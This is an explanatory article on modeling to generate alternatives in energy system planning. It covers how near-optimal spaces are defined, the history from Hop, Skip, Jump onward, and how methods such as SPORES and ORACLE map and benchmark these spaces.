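# How Wide Is the Space of Near-Optimal Energy and Infrastructure Plans?

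## What does it mean for an energy plan to be near-optimal?

Governments, grid operators and researchers use computer models called capacity-expansion models to plan energy systems years or decades ahead. The user supplies a demand forecast, a price for each technology, weather records and policy limits such as a cap on carbon dioxide. A solver then finds the mix of power plants, storage and transmission lines that meets demand at the lowest total cost. The output is one design, which specifies details such as how many gigawatts of wind power to build in a region and where to add power lines.

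A near-optimal plan is any design that meets every requirement in the model and costs at most slightly more than the cheapest design. Lombardi, van Greevenbroek and colleagues (2025), in *Near-optimal energy planning strategies with modeling to generate alternatives*, call the region around the cheapest design "flat", meaning that a planner can change that design a great deal without changing the total cost much.

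### What the solver chooses, and within which limits

Some of the unknowns are how much of each kind of plant to build at each place, how much storage to build, and how large to make the lines between places. The others concern operation, such as how much each plant generates in a given hour and when each battery charges. The solver solves for both together because the value of a wind farm depends on what the rest of the system can do when the wind drops.

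*The Near-Optimal Feasible Space of a Renewable Power System Model* (Neumann and Brown, 2019) describes a typical model in full. It covers the European power system at 100 locations over a year, in 4,380 two-hour steps. The model minimizes system cost, the yearly total of annualized investment and operating cost. Annualizing spreads the price of an asset over its life in equal yearly payments, much like a mortgage. In the paper's data, an onshore wind turbine costs €1,330 per kilowatt and lasts 25 years. At the paper's 4% discount rate, that comes to about €85 per kilowatt a year, plus €33 for upkeep. Beyond these fixed costs, running the turbine costs almost nothing. A combined-cycle gas plant costs €800 per kilowatt to build, but every megawatt-hour (MWh) it produces costs another €47, mostly for fuel.

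Without constraints, the cheapest plan would be to build nothing. So at every location and in every time step, local generation, power released from storage and power brought in by transmission lines must add up to demand. This rule alone gives 438,000 equations. A wind farm can produce no more than its capacity times the share the weather allows at that moment. The energy in storage must match what has gone in and out, including losses, and storage must end the year as full as it began. Neumann and Brown limit lines to 70% of their rating as a rough allowance for the failure of one line. On alternating-current lines, power must divide among parallel routes according to their electrical properties. Each region has room for a limited number of turbines, and total emissions must stay under the cap.

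Every cost and every limit here is a weighted sum of the unknowns. Modelers can therefore stack all the unknowns in one long list, x, and write the whole problem as a linear program:

minimize cᵀx subject to Ax ≤ b

The list c holds the price of each entry in x, so cᵀx is the system cost. Each row of the table A, together with the matching number in b, is a constraint. Suppose the wind at some site allows 30% of full output at three in the afternoon. Output g and capacity G must satisfy g − 0.3G ≤ 0, so the row for this constraint has 1 in the column for g, −0.3 in the column for G and zeros elsewhere. An equation such as the demand balance becomes two inequalities.

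These programs can have millions of unknowns. The European model in *G-ORACLE* (Hajikazemi and Steinke, 2026) has 34 locations and three-hour steps, with about 2.72 million unknowns and 5.64 million constraints. *A Parallelized Cutting-Plane Algorithm for Computationally Efficient Modelling to Generate Alternatives* (Lau, Pecci and Jenkins, 2025) uses a model of the continental United States with only 12 zones, but it covers 8,736 separate hours and has 14.3 million unknowns. Nearly all of the unknowns describe operation, and only a tiny fraction are investment decisions, which are what people argue about.

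### Cost slack and the near-optimal space

Write C* for the least system cost. The cost slack, ε, is the extra cost that a planner will accept above it, as a percentage. The near-optimal space is then the set of all designs x with

Ax ≤ b and cᵀx ≤ (1 + ε)C*

The old objective is now a constraint. At ε = 0, the space shrinks to the cheapest design, or to several if there is a tie. Studies mostly set ε between 2% and 20%, with 5% a common starting value according to PyPSA's *Modelling to Generate Alternatives (MGA)*, the user guide to an open-source package that many of these studies use. The mathematics does not determine the value of ε. Lombardi and colleagues find historical support for the usual range only from the United Kingdom, along with some recent pilot studies that asked stakeholders directly.

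People can't visualize a shape in 2.72 million dimensions, so they compare a few totals, called properties of interest, such as national wind capacity. Hajikazemi and Steinke compute these totals as z = Dx, where D is a second table. One row of D has ones in the columns for onshore wind capacity at each of the 34 locations and zeros elsewhere, so it adds up onshore wind capacity for the continent. The study uses eight such rows, six for kinds of generation and two for storage.

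The result is a projection of the near-optimal designs onto eight totals. A combination of totals belongs to it if at least one complete design, including its hour-by-hour operation, has those totals and stays under the cost cap. Two designs with equal totals but wind farms in different countries are the same point in the projection, so it doesn't show the choices in a dispute over where to build unless the properties of interest separate the regions.

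### A worked example

Take a country that needs 100 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity a year and can get it from two sources. Wind costs €50 per MWh and solar €52, everything included. A TWh is a million MWh, so with w for wind and s for solar, in TWh, and costs in millions of euros, the program is:

minimize 50w + 52s subject to w + s ≥ 100, w ≥ 0, s ≥ 0

The optimal plan costs €5 billion and is all wind, even though solar is only 4% more expensive. A minister who saw only this result might well conclude that the country has no use for solar.

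With a slack of 2%, a plan can cost up to €100 million more than the cheapest one. Each TWh switched from wind to solar adds €2 million, so up to 50 TWh, or half of the system's generation, can switch.

| Solar (TWh) | Wind (TWh) | System cost (€ million) | Above least cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 5,000 | 0% |
| 10 | 90 | 5,020 | 0.4% |
| 25 | 75 | 5,050 | 1% |
| 50 | 50 | 5,100 | 2% |
| 100 | 0 | 5,200 | 4% |

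The share of the system that can switch equals the slack divided by the price gap, so with 2% slack and a 4% gap, half of it can switch. If solar cost €55, the gap would be 10%, and only a fifth of the system could switch with the same slack. Near-optimal spaces are therefore wider where close substitutes exist.

Plotted with wind on one axis and solar on the other, the near-optimal space is a thin triangle. Its corners are all wind (100, 0), an even split (50, 50) and an all-wind system that produces 2 TWh too much (102, 0). Across this space, solar ranges from 0 to 50 TWh and wind from 50 to 102 TWh. Published results often take the form of such ranges, which are easy to misread. Combining the lowest wind figure with the lowest solar figure would supply only half the electricity the country needs. Lombardi and colleagues give the same warning about onshore and offshore wind, which can often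 replace each other, although a cheap system may need at least one of them.

Neumann and Brown point out that a single range has no gaps: for any value of a total between its minimum and its maximum, some near-optimal design has that value. This follows from convexity. Because the rules and the cost are all weighted sums, the entry-by-entry average of two designs obeys every rule and costs the average of the two. The argument fails when plants can be built only in whole units, because the average might then include half a nuclear reactor. Lau and colleagues also treat that harder case.

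Giving up less of the objective can also allow a larger change in the solution. In *An Optimal Solution is Not Enough*, Viens, Skolfield and colleagues (2025) built a two-variable problem in which the solver maximizes one quantity and ignores the other. At the maximum of 100, the ignored quantity can take any value from 1 to 100, so the value returned depends on the solver. They then tilted one edge of the feasible region very slightly, by no more than a different data source might. This made the optimum unique, with the ignored quantity at 1, but accepting a 1% reduction in the first quantity allows the second to reach 100. They designed the example to make this point, so it doesn't show how often real models behave this way.

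### What the example leaves out

Two prices per MWh cannot describe a power system, because electricity at noon is no substitute for electricity at midnight. A tutorial for the same package, PyPSA's *Modelling to Generate Alternatives*, uses a small model with one location and no grid, but with weather through time, batteries and hydrogen storage. Dividing each technology's cost by the electricity it delivers in the optimum gives about 52 per MWh for solar and 63 for wind. The least-cost design still takes twice as much energy from wind as from solar, whereas the reasoning in the worked example would have the country build only solar.

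The tutorial then minimizes wind capacity while allowing 5% slack in total cost. Wind capacity falls from 32.5 to 21.3 gigawatts (GW), and solar rises from 26.1 to 41.5 GW. Batteries grow from 14.9 to 22.1 GW, and the hydrogen store grows from 3.8 to 6.1 TWh. Yearly spending on wind and solar together drops by 0.34 billion, while spending on batteries and hydrogen storage rises by 0.80 billion. The extra cost of using less wind therefore comes mostly from storage, and it prevents the plan from dropping wind entirely within the 5% slack. In the worked example, the same slack would have paid for an all-solar country with €50 million left over.

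The grid matters in a similar way. Viens and colleagues compare three versions of the problem of running existing plants on a network: one that ignores the lines, one with limits on the lines, and one that adds a linear approximation of how power actually flows. They prove that at any given cost level, the set of acceptable solutions in a simpler version contains the set in a more detailed one, so leaving out the grid never removes options. This holds when the budget is a fixed amount in euros. If the budget is instead set as a percentage above the least cost, leaving out the grid can lower both the least cost and the budget, and the theorem no longer shows which version has the larger set.

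Detail can also add options. Viens and colleagues note that when two parts of a network each have their own alternatives, together they can have as many as the number for one part multiplied by the number for the other.

### Uncertain inputs and missing considerations

Planners face two kinds of uncertainty about a least-cost design. Parametric uncertainty is about the model's inputs, such as future demand, the price of gas, and the cost of a turbine in 2040. Structural uncertainty is about what the model's equations leave out or get wrong. For example, Aditya Sinha at Carnegie Mellon University notes that the cheapest plan may add nuclear power, which the public may refuse, and that public acceptance is hard to write as a constraint.

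In the worked example, input uncertainty is the chance that solar will cost €49 instead of €52, which would change the cheapest design from all wind to all solar. Structural uncertainty comes from the village's refusal to have turbines on its hill, which varying the price of solar would not reveal.

Modeling to generate alternatives (MGA), the family of methods that search the near-optimal space, mainly addresses structural uncertainty. It keeps the inputs fixed and varies the design, so people who know about the village can look for a design that spares it. Neumann and Brown therefore call MGA a complement to methods that vary the inputs. Adding the missing concern to the model and solving again sometimes works, and Lombardi and colleagues recommend it when there are two or three clear goals. But they argue that large planning problems have many goals, which are often unclear at the start.

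The two kinds of doubt overlap more than these definitions suggest. In *Energy Scenario Exploration with Modeling to Generate Alternatives (MGA)*, DeCarolis, Babaee and colleagues (2016) observe that each alternative is also the optimum of a model with somewhat different costs. In the worked example, if solar turns out €2 cheaper, the even split ties with every other mix as the cheapest design. An alternative therefore also gives some information about input errors, but not about how likely they are.

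Alternatives help most when the model omits a preference, since some of them will probably suit that preference better than the optimum does. They are less help when the model omits a physical constraint, because some of them may not work at all. In a three-location network from Viens and colleagues, running a single generator at full output is a least-cost solution in all three simplified models but infeasible under the full physics of alternating current. Viens and colleagues suggest checking each alternative against the fuller physics afterwards, which works only if at least one alternative passes.

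A planner who chooses a near-optimal design instead of the cheapest one loses at most ε in money, because the cost cap sets that limit. The cap does not limit losses that the model leaves out, but the cheapest design has no special protection against those either. This matters to anyone who settles for less than the optimum, such as a ministry that wants to avoid a fight over a power line, or an AI system built as a quantilizer, which draws at random from the best fraction of its options.

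## Where did the search for near-optimal alternatives come from?

Engineers who planned sewers and land use faced the problem of considerations missing from their models before energy modelers did. By the 1970s they could compute a least-cost sewer network for a whole region, but these plans did not gain wide acceptance. In *Some Simple-Minded Observations on the Role of Optimization in Public Systems Decision-Making*, Liebman (1976) attributed this to the problems themselves, which often have vague goals and constraints that nobody can state exactly.

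### Brill's argument

E. Downey Brill, a civil engineer at the University of Illinois, took the complaint further in a 1979 *Management Science* paper, *The Use of Optimization Models in Public-Sector Planning*. Modelers who worried about leaving things out usually added objectives. A multiobjective model scores every plan on, say, cost and land, and keeps those that cannot improve on one score without getting worse on the other. The plans it keeps form a trade-off curve, and the rest are called the inferior region. Brill argued that when the model omits something important, the best plan may lie in that region.

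Suppose a model compares three sites for a sewage plant. Site A costs $10 million and takes 4 hectares, site B costs $11 million and takes 3, and site C costs $11 million and takes 4. The model keeps A and B but drops C, because A is cheaper on the same amount of land and B takes less land for the same money. If A and B are upwind of a school and C is not, the town may well prefer C, but C won't be among the options it sees.

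Adding smell as a third objective would bring C back, but *Methods for Generating Alternative Solutions to Water Resources Planning Problems* (Chang, Brill and Hopkins, 1981) explains why adding objectives is only a partial fix. Somebody has to think of smell and put a number on it before the model runs. Computing the whole trade-off surface can become impractical with many more than two objectives, and many of the plans on it are nearly alike. The larger model usually still lacks at least one objective, so Brill's argument applies to it too. Computing is less of an obstacle now than in 1981, but missing objectives are still as much of a problem.

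Brill also pointed out that if people's willingness to trade one goal for another changes irregularly, several quite different plans can each look better than similar plans. A search that settles on one of them misses the others.

The argument doesn't help a planner decide where to look, because the inferior region also contains nearly all the bad plans. Brill's group therefore assumed that the goals in the model matter enough to rule out any plan that does much worse on them. Within that limit they looked for plans that differed as much as possible, and left the choice to people. The cost slack expresses this assumption as a number. If the town would pay 30% more to keep the smell away from the school, a search with 10% slack can miss the plan the town wants.

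### Hop, Skip, Jump

Brill's method for finding such plans has the name Hop, Skip, Jump, or HSJ. Brill, Chang and Hopkins (1982), in *Modeling to Generate Alternatives*, presented it with an illustration from land-use planning. It needs only the original model and an ordinary solver:

1. Solve the model and record the least cost, C*.
2. Choose a slack ε and cap the cost at (1 + ε)C*.
3. List every variable that is above zero in the design just found, and call the list K.
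4. Drop the cost objective and instead minimize the sum of the variables in K, subject to the original constraints and the cost cap.
5. Add to K any variable that the new design uses for the first time, and repeat step 4. Stop when no new design appears or K contains every variable.

The objective in step 4 is the sum of xₖ over all k in K, so a linear program stays linear. Because K accumulates, each new design avoids what all the earlier ones relied on, not just what the optimum relied on. Chang and colleagues criticized an earlier method that searched for plans sharing few sites with the optimum, because those plans could closely resemble one another.

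In the two-source country from the worked example, K starts with wind alone. With 2% slack, the first round minimizes wind and arrives at the even split. K then contains both sources, so the second round minimizes their sum. Demand requires that sum to be at least 100 TWh, and every mix from all wind to the even split reaches this minimum, so the solver may return a design it has already found. The search then ends with two designs.

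Chang and colleagues tested Brill's claim directly on a hypothetical land-use planning problem. They left one issue out of the model and then checked whether the alternatives differed on it. They report that HSJ produced numerous plans that did well on the modeled objectives and differed on the omitted issue. This supports the idea that varied plans can also differ in ways nobody modeled. It is weaker evidence about real planning, where researchers don't choose the omitted issue beforehand.

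### Sewers for a region

The group's water study shows in more detail how HSJ behaves. The model has 15 wastewater sources, 12 possible sites for treatment plants and 15 possible sewer links. Each facility has a yes-or-no variable for building it and a continuous variable for its size, and the model has 56 variables in all. The cheapest system costs $1.917 million a year and has six plants joined by nine sewers. The constraints require four of the plants.

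With a slack of 10%, HSJ finds a nine-plant system for $2.076 million that uses none of the nine original sewers, although one new sewer follows the route of an old one in the opposite direction. The next round gives eleven plants and four sewers for $2.108 million, right at the cap. Every size variable has now been above zero at least once, so the procedure stops. Chang and colleagues note that the more scattered systems might do better on matters outside the model, such as water quality or the later reuse of treated water.

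They then changed the slack. With 5% they got four different systems, and with 20% only three. The last of those three has a plant at every site and costs about 11% more than the optimum. More slack lets the solver swap more facilities at once, so HSJ runs out of unused variables sooner. The number of alternatives it returns is therefore a poor measure of how wide the near-optimal space is.

Small changes to the objective also mattered. When the researchers maximized the variables that earlier plans had not used, instead of minimizing those the plans had used, the solver sent sewage from one place to its neighbor and some of it back again, which counted as a difference. Their numerical measures of difference also left out distance, so moving a plant across the road counted as much as moving it across the region.

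Nobody knew how much slack to allow, so the group also tried a softer version of HSJ. It gives each plan a satisfaction score for cost, which falls from 1 at the least cost to 0 at 10% above it, and another for how little the plan reuses from earlier ones. The solver maximizes the lower of the two scores. The first alternative cost about 5% more than the least-cost plan. The modeler no longer sets a slack but still has to choose the points where satisfaction reaches zero.

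### Choosing the objective at random

A random method developed alongside HSJ. Its obvious version draws whole plans at random, which Chang and colleagues showed to be inefficient. The 12 sites allow 4,095 combinations of plants, and their solver had found 32 systems within 10% of least cost. A random draw therefore has about a 1 in 128 chance of finding one of these, and finding five takes roughly 640 draws. Recognizing that four of the sites must have plants improves the odds to about 1 in 8. These odds are optimistic because they cover only the plants, and choosing sewers at random as well would fail more often.

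The method they adopted randomizes the objective. The program picks four of the 28 size variables at random, and the solver maximizes their sum under the original constraints and the cost cap, so every result is a working plan within the budget. Ten runs with a 10% slack gave systems costing between 1.4% and 5.3% more than the optimum. Two of the ten were identical, since different objectives can lead to the same plan. Each variable had about a 21% chance of never being picked in the ten runs.

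The third approach was to screen the 32 systems the solver had listed for the ten that differed most. The list was incomplete because the solver stopped exploring a branch of its search once it had found a working system there.

| Method | Systems found | How they tend to differ |
|---|---|---|
| HSJ, 10% slack | 3 | From a few large plants to many small ones |
| Random objective, 10% slack | 10, two of them identical | Similar numbers of plants and sewers, in different places |
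| List and screen, 10% slack | 10 chosen from 32 | Part of the system stays fixed while the rest changes |

All three methods searched the same model under the same cap. Someone who saw only the HSJ results would think the choice was about centralization, and someone who saw only the random results would think it was about location. Chang and colleagues concluded that none of the methods was best in general. HSJ gave the largest differences in its first few plans, while the random method kept producing new plans. Random runs are also independent, so many machines can share the work, whereas each HSJ round needs the result of the one before. This made little difference when a solution took two or three seconds on a university computer, but it matters more for large models.

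### The move into energy

For years the method was used mostly in environmental planning. In *Interval Parameter Modelling To Generate Alternatives*, for example, Huang, Yin and colleagues (1994) extended HSJ to handle uncertain inputs and wrote software for environmental decisions.

Joseph DeCarolis, an engineer at North Carolina State University, argued in 2011 for using the method in energy, with the US power sector as his example. Accounts differ on when it was first put to real use. DeCarolis and colleagues describe the 2011 paper as a discussion of the method's usefulness and say their own 2016 study was the first published application to an energy-system optimization model. Lombardi and colleagues, writing in 2025, date the first successful use to more than a decade earlier.

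The 2016 study used Temoa, an open-source model that DeCarolis's group built, to plan US electricity and part of the car fleet from 2015 to 2050. A cap that cut carbon dioxide emissions by 40% added 0.4% to the total cost, and one that cut them by 80% added 1.9%. With the 40% cap in place, the researchers ran four rounds of HSJ at each slack of 1%, 2%, 5% and 10%. They measured slack from the least cost without any climate policy, so at 1% slack a design could cost only about 0.6% more than the cheapest one that met the cap. One of the designs at 1% slack still cut emissions by 63%, mostly with wind, nuclear power and coal plants that capture their carbon.

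They adapted HSJ in two ways. First, they minimized a weighted sum of each technology's total output over the 35 years, because a plant can exist without running much. Second, they tested two ways of setting the weights, which determine the search direction of each run. With whole-number weights, a technology's weight goes up by 1 every time a design uses it. With share weights, it goes up by the technology's share of its sector's output, so a coal fleet that supplies 42% of electricity in one design and 10% in the next has a weight of 0.52 in the round after that.

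Whole-number weights brought in more kinds of technology, but every design emitted the maximum the cap allowed, 60% of the 2015 level. Share weights produced designs that emitted from 16% to 60% of the 2015 level. Someone who saw only the first set of designs might have concluded that deeper cuts were impossible within the budget, when the weights were the reason none appeared.

In the 16 runs with share weights, solar power appeared only twice, both times at 10% slack, and reached 9% of electricity in 2050. DeCarolis and colleagues then set the weights on solar and plug-in cars to zero and ran the model again at 2% slack. Solar reached 18%, the most the model's growth limit allowed. HSJ penalizes technologies that earlier designs used, but it doesn't favor solar over any other technology they left out. So a technology's absence from a handful of HSJ designs is weak evidence that a cheap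 system cannot include it.

DeCarolis and colleagues also varied the discount rate, which sets how much less a future dollar counts than a present one. Raising it from 5% to 10% hardly changed the cheapest capped design, but the alternatives at 2% slack then resembled those at 5% slack under the lower rate. Spending near 2050 counts for little at a high discount rate, so the same slack buys more equipment late in the plan. The model treats the country as one place, divides the day into four segments and leaves out the seasons, so the results are more useful for understanding the method than American energy. DeCarolis and colleagues themselves put more weight on the approach than on the numbers.

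James Price and Ilkka Keppo applied the approach to a global model in 2017. Lombardi and colleagues say MGA spread to integrated assessment models a few years after it reached energy modelling. These models cover economic and environmental change worldwide but represent the energy system in less detail. Their size makes repeated solving burdensome, and each HSJ alternative requires another full solve.

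### Why uptake was slow

Energy researchers already explored several futures by writing scenarios, each with its own story and assumptions, and finding the cheapest system for each one. DeCarolis and colleagues objected that detailed stories make a future seem more likely than it is, and that a few scenarios leave most possible designs unexamined. But a team with three scenarios could reasonably think it had covered its uncertainty.

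Lombardi and colleagues, who develop MGA methods themselves, blame the slow uptake partly on the appeal of a single, exact-looking answer and on decision-makers who don't realize how fragile that answer is. Computing power was another barrier, because researchers wanted finer maps and shorter time steps and often used their spare computer time to study uncertain inputs. MGA could also produce hundreds of designs when officials had asked for something simple. The early studies mostly compared national totals of wind or solar, which are little help in debates over where to build.

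The number of energy studies built around MGA has risen quickly in recent years. Since 2020, a growing share have introduced new techniques, such as searches that run in parallel or look for differences in location, instead of applying older ones. But in 2025 Lombardi and colleagues found that most energy-transition studies reported one cheapest design for each of a few scenarios.

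## How do algorithms map the near-optimal designs?

Nearly all the methods that map the near-optimal space repeat one step. The modeler chooses a search direction w, which gives a weight to each property of interest. A solver then finds the design with the highest weighted sum that still meets every requirement and stays under the cost cap:

maximize wᵀDx subject to Ax ≤ b and cᵀx ≤ (1 + ε)C*

A weight of 1 on solar and 0 on everything else gives the design with the most solar that the budget allows, and changing the 1 to −1 gives the design with the least. Hop, Skip, Jump (HSJ) uses the same step, with negative weights on whatever earlier designs contained.

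Each solve produces a complete working design. It also sets a limit on all the others, because no near-optimal design can have a higher weighted sum than the one the solver returned. In the worked example's two-source country, with 2% slack, maximizing solar gives the even split and proves that no plan within the budget has more than 50 TWh of solar.

Each step of the mapping requires solving the whole model once, including its hour-by-hour operation. Turan, Moret and Bardow (2025), in *ORACLE*, put this at about four hours for a detailed European model. The cost cap can also make a solve harder than the original least-cost problem. In the 12-zone model of the United States that Lau and colleagues used, the solver approached a feasible solution much more slowly with 10% slack than with 200% slack or in the least-cost problem. Their solver moves through the interior of the feasible region,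 and a tight budget makes that region so thin that the solver must take short steps. A good method therefore has to reveal a lot about the near-optimal designs in a few solves, and the methods differ mainly in how they choose the directions.

### Ranges and random directions

The simplest method is to minimize and maximize each property separately. With eight properties this takes 16 solves, which can all run at the same time. The method is guaranteed to find the true range of every property, but it doesn't show which combinations of values are possible. In the worked example, the near-optimal triangle fills only 2% of the box formed by the wind and solar ranges.

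Another option is to draw every weight at random between −1 and 1. Two random directions in a space with many dimensions are usually almost at right angles, so the first few searches explore different parts of the space. With unlimited runs, this method finds every corner, but it guarantees nothing after a fixed number of runs. A variant called Efficient Random Generation uses only the weights −1, 0 and 1. It eventually finds the range of every property but may never find some corners. In the worked example, the least-cost corner is the only best answer when cutting wind has some weight, but less than cutting solar, and weights of −1, 0 and 1 cannot represent that combination.

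Lau, Patankar and Jenkins (2024), in *Measuring exploration*, compared four existing methods on capacity-expansion models. Turan and colleagues report that, in this comparison, HSJ mapped only a small volume of the near-optimal space. Lau and colleagues later studied the US grid with a combination of methods from the 2024 paper. Three-quarters of the runs minimize or maximize a total, and the rest use random directions.

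### Searching for different places

To find designs that differ in location, a method called SPORES, short for spatially explicit practically optimal alternatives, attaches a penalty to each technology at each location. After every round, the penalty grows by the share of the site's potential that the latest design used:

new penalty = old penalty + capacity built ÷ largest capacity possible there

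If a region has room for 10 GW of wind and the design builds 8 GW there, the penalty on wind in that region rises by 0.8. In another region with the same room, where the design builds only 1 GW, it rises by 0.1. The next solve minimizes the sum of capacity times penalty under the cost cap, so turbines tend to move to regions that earlier designs left alone, even if the national total stays the same.

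These penalties rarely push a design to the edge of the near-optimal space, so SPORES also runs batches of searches that start from the space's extremes. For example, one batch adds a term to the objective that minimizes the continent's bioenergy capacity, and another adds a term that maximizes it. The batches can run in parallel, but the rounds within each batch must run in sequence.

*What is redundant and what is not?* (Lombardi, Pickering and Pfenninger, 2022) tested four penalty rules on a European power model with 97 locations and a 10% slack. The rules were the share rule above, a fixed penalty for every use, a random penalty, and a penalty based on how far a location's capacity lies from its average in earlier designs. Each rule produced 210 designs, 50 from the main search and 160 from the batches. The choice of rule hardly affected the outer limits of the space, as long as the searches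 started from the extremes.

The rules did produce different designs within those limits. The average-based and random rules produced a wider variety of technology mixes. The share rule and the fixed penalty produced fewer mixes, but more ways to place the same mix on the map. Lombardi and colleagues then looked for designs that used no bioenergy and had a concentration of onshore wind in any one region at least 20% lower than in the least-cost design. Only the share rule and the random rule had produced any, and the design from the random rule needed about three times as much onshore wind in total.

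When the researchers cut the pull toward the extremes to a tenth of its strength, no rule found such a design. Lombardi and colleagues recommend starting with a mix of the average-based and share rules, then using feedback from the people affected to decide where to search next.

### Building a shape from known designs

The methods so far return a list of designs. Modeling All Alternatives, which Pedersen and colleagues published in 2021, is meant to map the whole space. As Hajikazemi and Steinke describe it, the method first finds the least and greatest value of each property, then forms the convex hull of the results, which is the shape a rubber band would take around pins on a board. The solver then searches straight outward from each flat side of the hull. If it finds a design beyond that side, the hull grows to include it; otherwise, the side is part of the true boundary.

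Hajikazemi and Steinke say that this process must recover the near-optimal space in a finite number of rounds because the space has a finite number of corners. Turan and colleagues list the method as one that converges with unlimited rounds. The number of rounds can be very large, so in practice researchers stop when the hull's volume barely grows. That rule doesn't limit how much of the space they may have missed. The work of computing the hull can also grow quickly. With m points and n properties, it can grow as m to the power n/2, rounded down, so with eight properties, doubling the number of points can multiply the work by 16. In practice the method can handle about eight to ten properties.

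*Modelling to Generate Continuous Alternatives* (Lau, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses only the hull's points, without computing its sides. Since the average of two near-optimal designs is also near-optimal, any weighted average of the known designs is a valid new one, as long as the weights are positive and add up to 1. The solver can then search over a few hundred weights instead of the millions of unknowns in the original model.

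They tested this on a three-zone model of New England with 200 alternatives at 10% slack. Each alternative had taken about 600 seconds to compute. On a laptop with a free solver, 50 blends took 0.03 seconds in total. They also added a limit on gas capacity and ran 200 new searches in 2.17 seconds. This is fast enough to answer questions during a meeting, such as how much room is left if the region builds no more than 15 GW of gas.

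Blending can also produce designs for a tighter budget. Mixing 60% of a design at the 10% cap with 40% of the least-cost design gives one that costs at most 6% extra. Lau and colleagues produced a set of alternatives for a 6% budget this way in 0.35 seconds. The true 6% space may be wider than this set, because blends always lie between known designs. Blending therefore cannot make up for a poor initial search. For example, if no known design has less than 5 GW of gas, no blend will either.

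Blending gives exact values for capacities and anything proportional to them, such as land use. Operating results are only approximate, because a blend averages the hourly schedules, whereas a real operator would work out a new schedule for the new mix of plants. When Lau and colleagues put the 50 blends back into the full model, blending had overstated the system cost by about 3% on average and by up to 7%. Emissions were generally within 10% of the correct value, with some outliers, and figures for single zones were less reliable. A planner who likes a blend can fix its capacities and rerun only the operation, which is much easier than a full solve.

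### ORACLE and the missing stopping rule

A planner with 200 designs would like to know whether there is something very different that the search missed. Turan and colleagues designed ORACLE to answer this by using both results of every solve, the design and the limit. It maintains two shapes. The inner shape consists of all blends of known designs, so everything in it is near-optimal. The outer shape consists of everything that the known limits have not yet excluded, so every near-optimal design is in it. The method then works as follows:

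1. Build a first inner shape from the least-cost design and any other known designs, and a first outer shape from known limits, such as the range of each property.
2. Find the point of the outer shape that is farthest from the inner shape. This is the trial point.
3. Stop if that distance is within the tolerance the planner has chosen.
4. Otherwise, solve the full model for the near-optimal design closest to the trial point.
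5. Add this design to the inner shape. If the trial point was not near-optimal itself, cut it off the outer shape with a flat boundary through the new design. Return to step 2.

The distance in step 2, for an outer shape O and an inner shape I, is

d = max over z in O of (min over y in I of ‖z − y‖)

where ‖z − y‖ is the largest difference in any one property. The true space lies between the two shapes, so no near-optimal combination can be farther than d from some blend of known designs. If d is 0.1 GW, then for every cheap combination of capacities there is a known blend that differs by at most 0.1 GW in each technology.

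In the two-source country, the least-cost design and the extremes of wind and solar give the three corners of the triangle, and their ranges give the box around it. The box corner farthest from the triangle has 102 TWh of wind and 50 TWh of solar. The closest near-optimal plan has about 76.5 TWh of wind and 24.5 TWh of solar, so d is 25.5 TWh. The boundary through that plan is the cost cap, and cutting the box along it removes that corner. The farthest remaining point has 50 TWh of wind and no solar. The near-optimal plan closest to it has 75 TWh of wind and 25 TWh of solar, and the new boundary is the demand requirement. The outer and inner shapes are now the same triangle, so d is zero and the search stops.

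The inner shape was already complete before the first round. Both rounds served only to prove that nothing was missing.

The solve in step 4 also gives the slope of each cut. Turan and colleagues add a second cut based on cost. They fix the properties at the new design's values and minimize the cost again, which gives the rate at which the least cost changes with each property. Because the least cost is a convex function of the properties, a straight-line extrapolation from these rates never overestimates it, so any point where the estimate exceeds the cap cannot be near-optimal. The second cut speeds up convergence but requires another solve in each round.

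### The Swiss benchmark

Turan and colleagues compared ORACLE with five other methods on a model of the whole Swiss energy system in 2050. The model treats the country as one place, represents the year with 12 typical days and takes less than a minute to solve. They used a slack of 10% and mapped six capacities: solar, onshore wind, nuclear, gas plants with and without carbon capture, and coal plants with carbon capture. They ran each method until they could show that every near-optimal design was within 0.1 GW of the method's blends, or until it reached 200 rounds.

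ORACLE reduced the gap to 1 GW in 30 rounds and to 0.1 GW in 144. None of the other methods reached 1 GW in 200 rounds. HSJ hardly improved, and SPORES improved quickly before leveling off. The three methods based on random directions or on minimizing and maximizing each property cut the gap from 40 GW to about 4.5 GW.

Those 4.5 GW are the gap that these methods could certify from their own results. To find out how much they had actually missed, Turan and colleagues compared their inner shapes with ORACLE's final outer shape, which lies within 0.1 GW of the true space:

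| Method | Rounds | Gap it could certify | Gap to ORACLE's final outer shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORACLE | 144 | 0.1 GW | 0.1 GW |
| Random directions | 200 | about 4.5 GW | about 0.8 GW |
| Minimum and maximum, then random | 200 | about 4.5 GW | about 0.8 GW |
| Efficient Random Generation | 200 | about 4.5 GW | about 2 GW |

Random directions had mapped the space fairly well, but nobody could have known this from their results alone. Their inner shapes had almost the same volume as ORACLE's, but their outer shapes were much larger, because a random direction rarely points at the part of the outer shape that most needs cutting. In the two-source country, too, the gap was still 25.5 TWh when the list of corners was already complete.

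A search can also find nearly all of the volume and still miss extreme designs. The tip of the triangle, where solar exceeds 45 TWh, holds a tenth of the range of solar but only 1% of the area, so a search that missed it could still find the other 99%. In the Swiss test, the volumes of the inner shapes from the better methods all leveled off after about 50 rounds, although some of the shapes were still incomplete. The shapes from HSJ and SPORES were smaller and grew even less, so a rule that stops when the volume stops growing would have ended those searches too early.

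Turan and colleagues also searched for the near-optimal design that was least like anything on another method's list. For the method that starts with minimums and maximums, this was a system with moderate amounts of solar, wind, gas, and gas with carbon capture. The closest design on its list had a lot of wind and no solar. They warn that readers could wrongly conclude the moderate mix is not viable. But they compared it only with individual designs, not blends of them. Since the blends come within 0.8 GW of the whole space, averaging the listed designs would give a design very close to the moderate mix. HSJ's omissions were more serious. It missed a system with large amounts of gas, wind, and solar together, and its inner shape was so small that blending would not have helped much.

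Several features of the test favor ORACLE. Each of its rounds can include two model solves, so 144 rounds can involve up to 288 solves, although the second solve in a round takes less computation. SPORES looks for differences in location, and this model has none, so the researchers had to adapt it, in consultation with its developers. The benchmark covers one small model with six properties, so it doesn't show how the ranking would change with hundreds of locations.

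### G-ORACLE

Finding the trial point became ORACLE's bottleneck. This step has one optimization inside another, because the solver has to find the closest blend for each candidate point and then choose the candidate farthest from its closest blend. Turan and colleagues converted this into a single problem with yes-or-no variables, but the number of variables grows with every design added. After about 100 rounds in the Swiss test, finding the trial point took more time than running the energy model.

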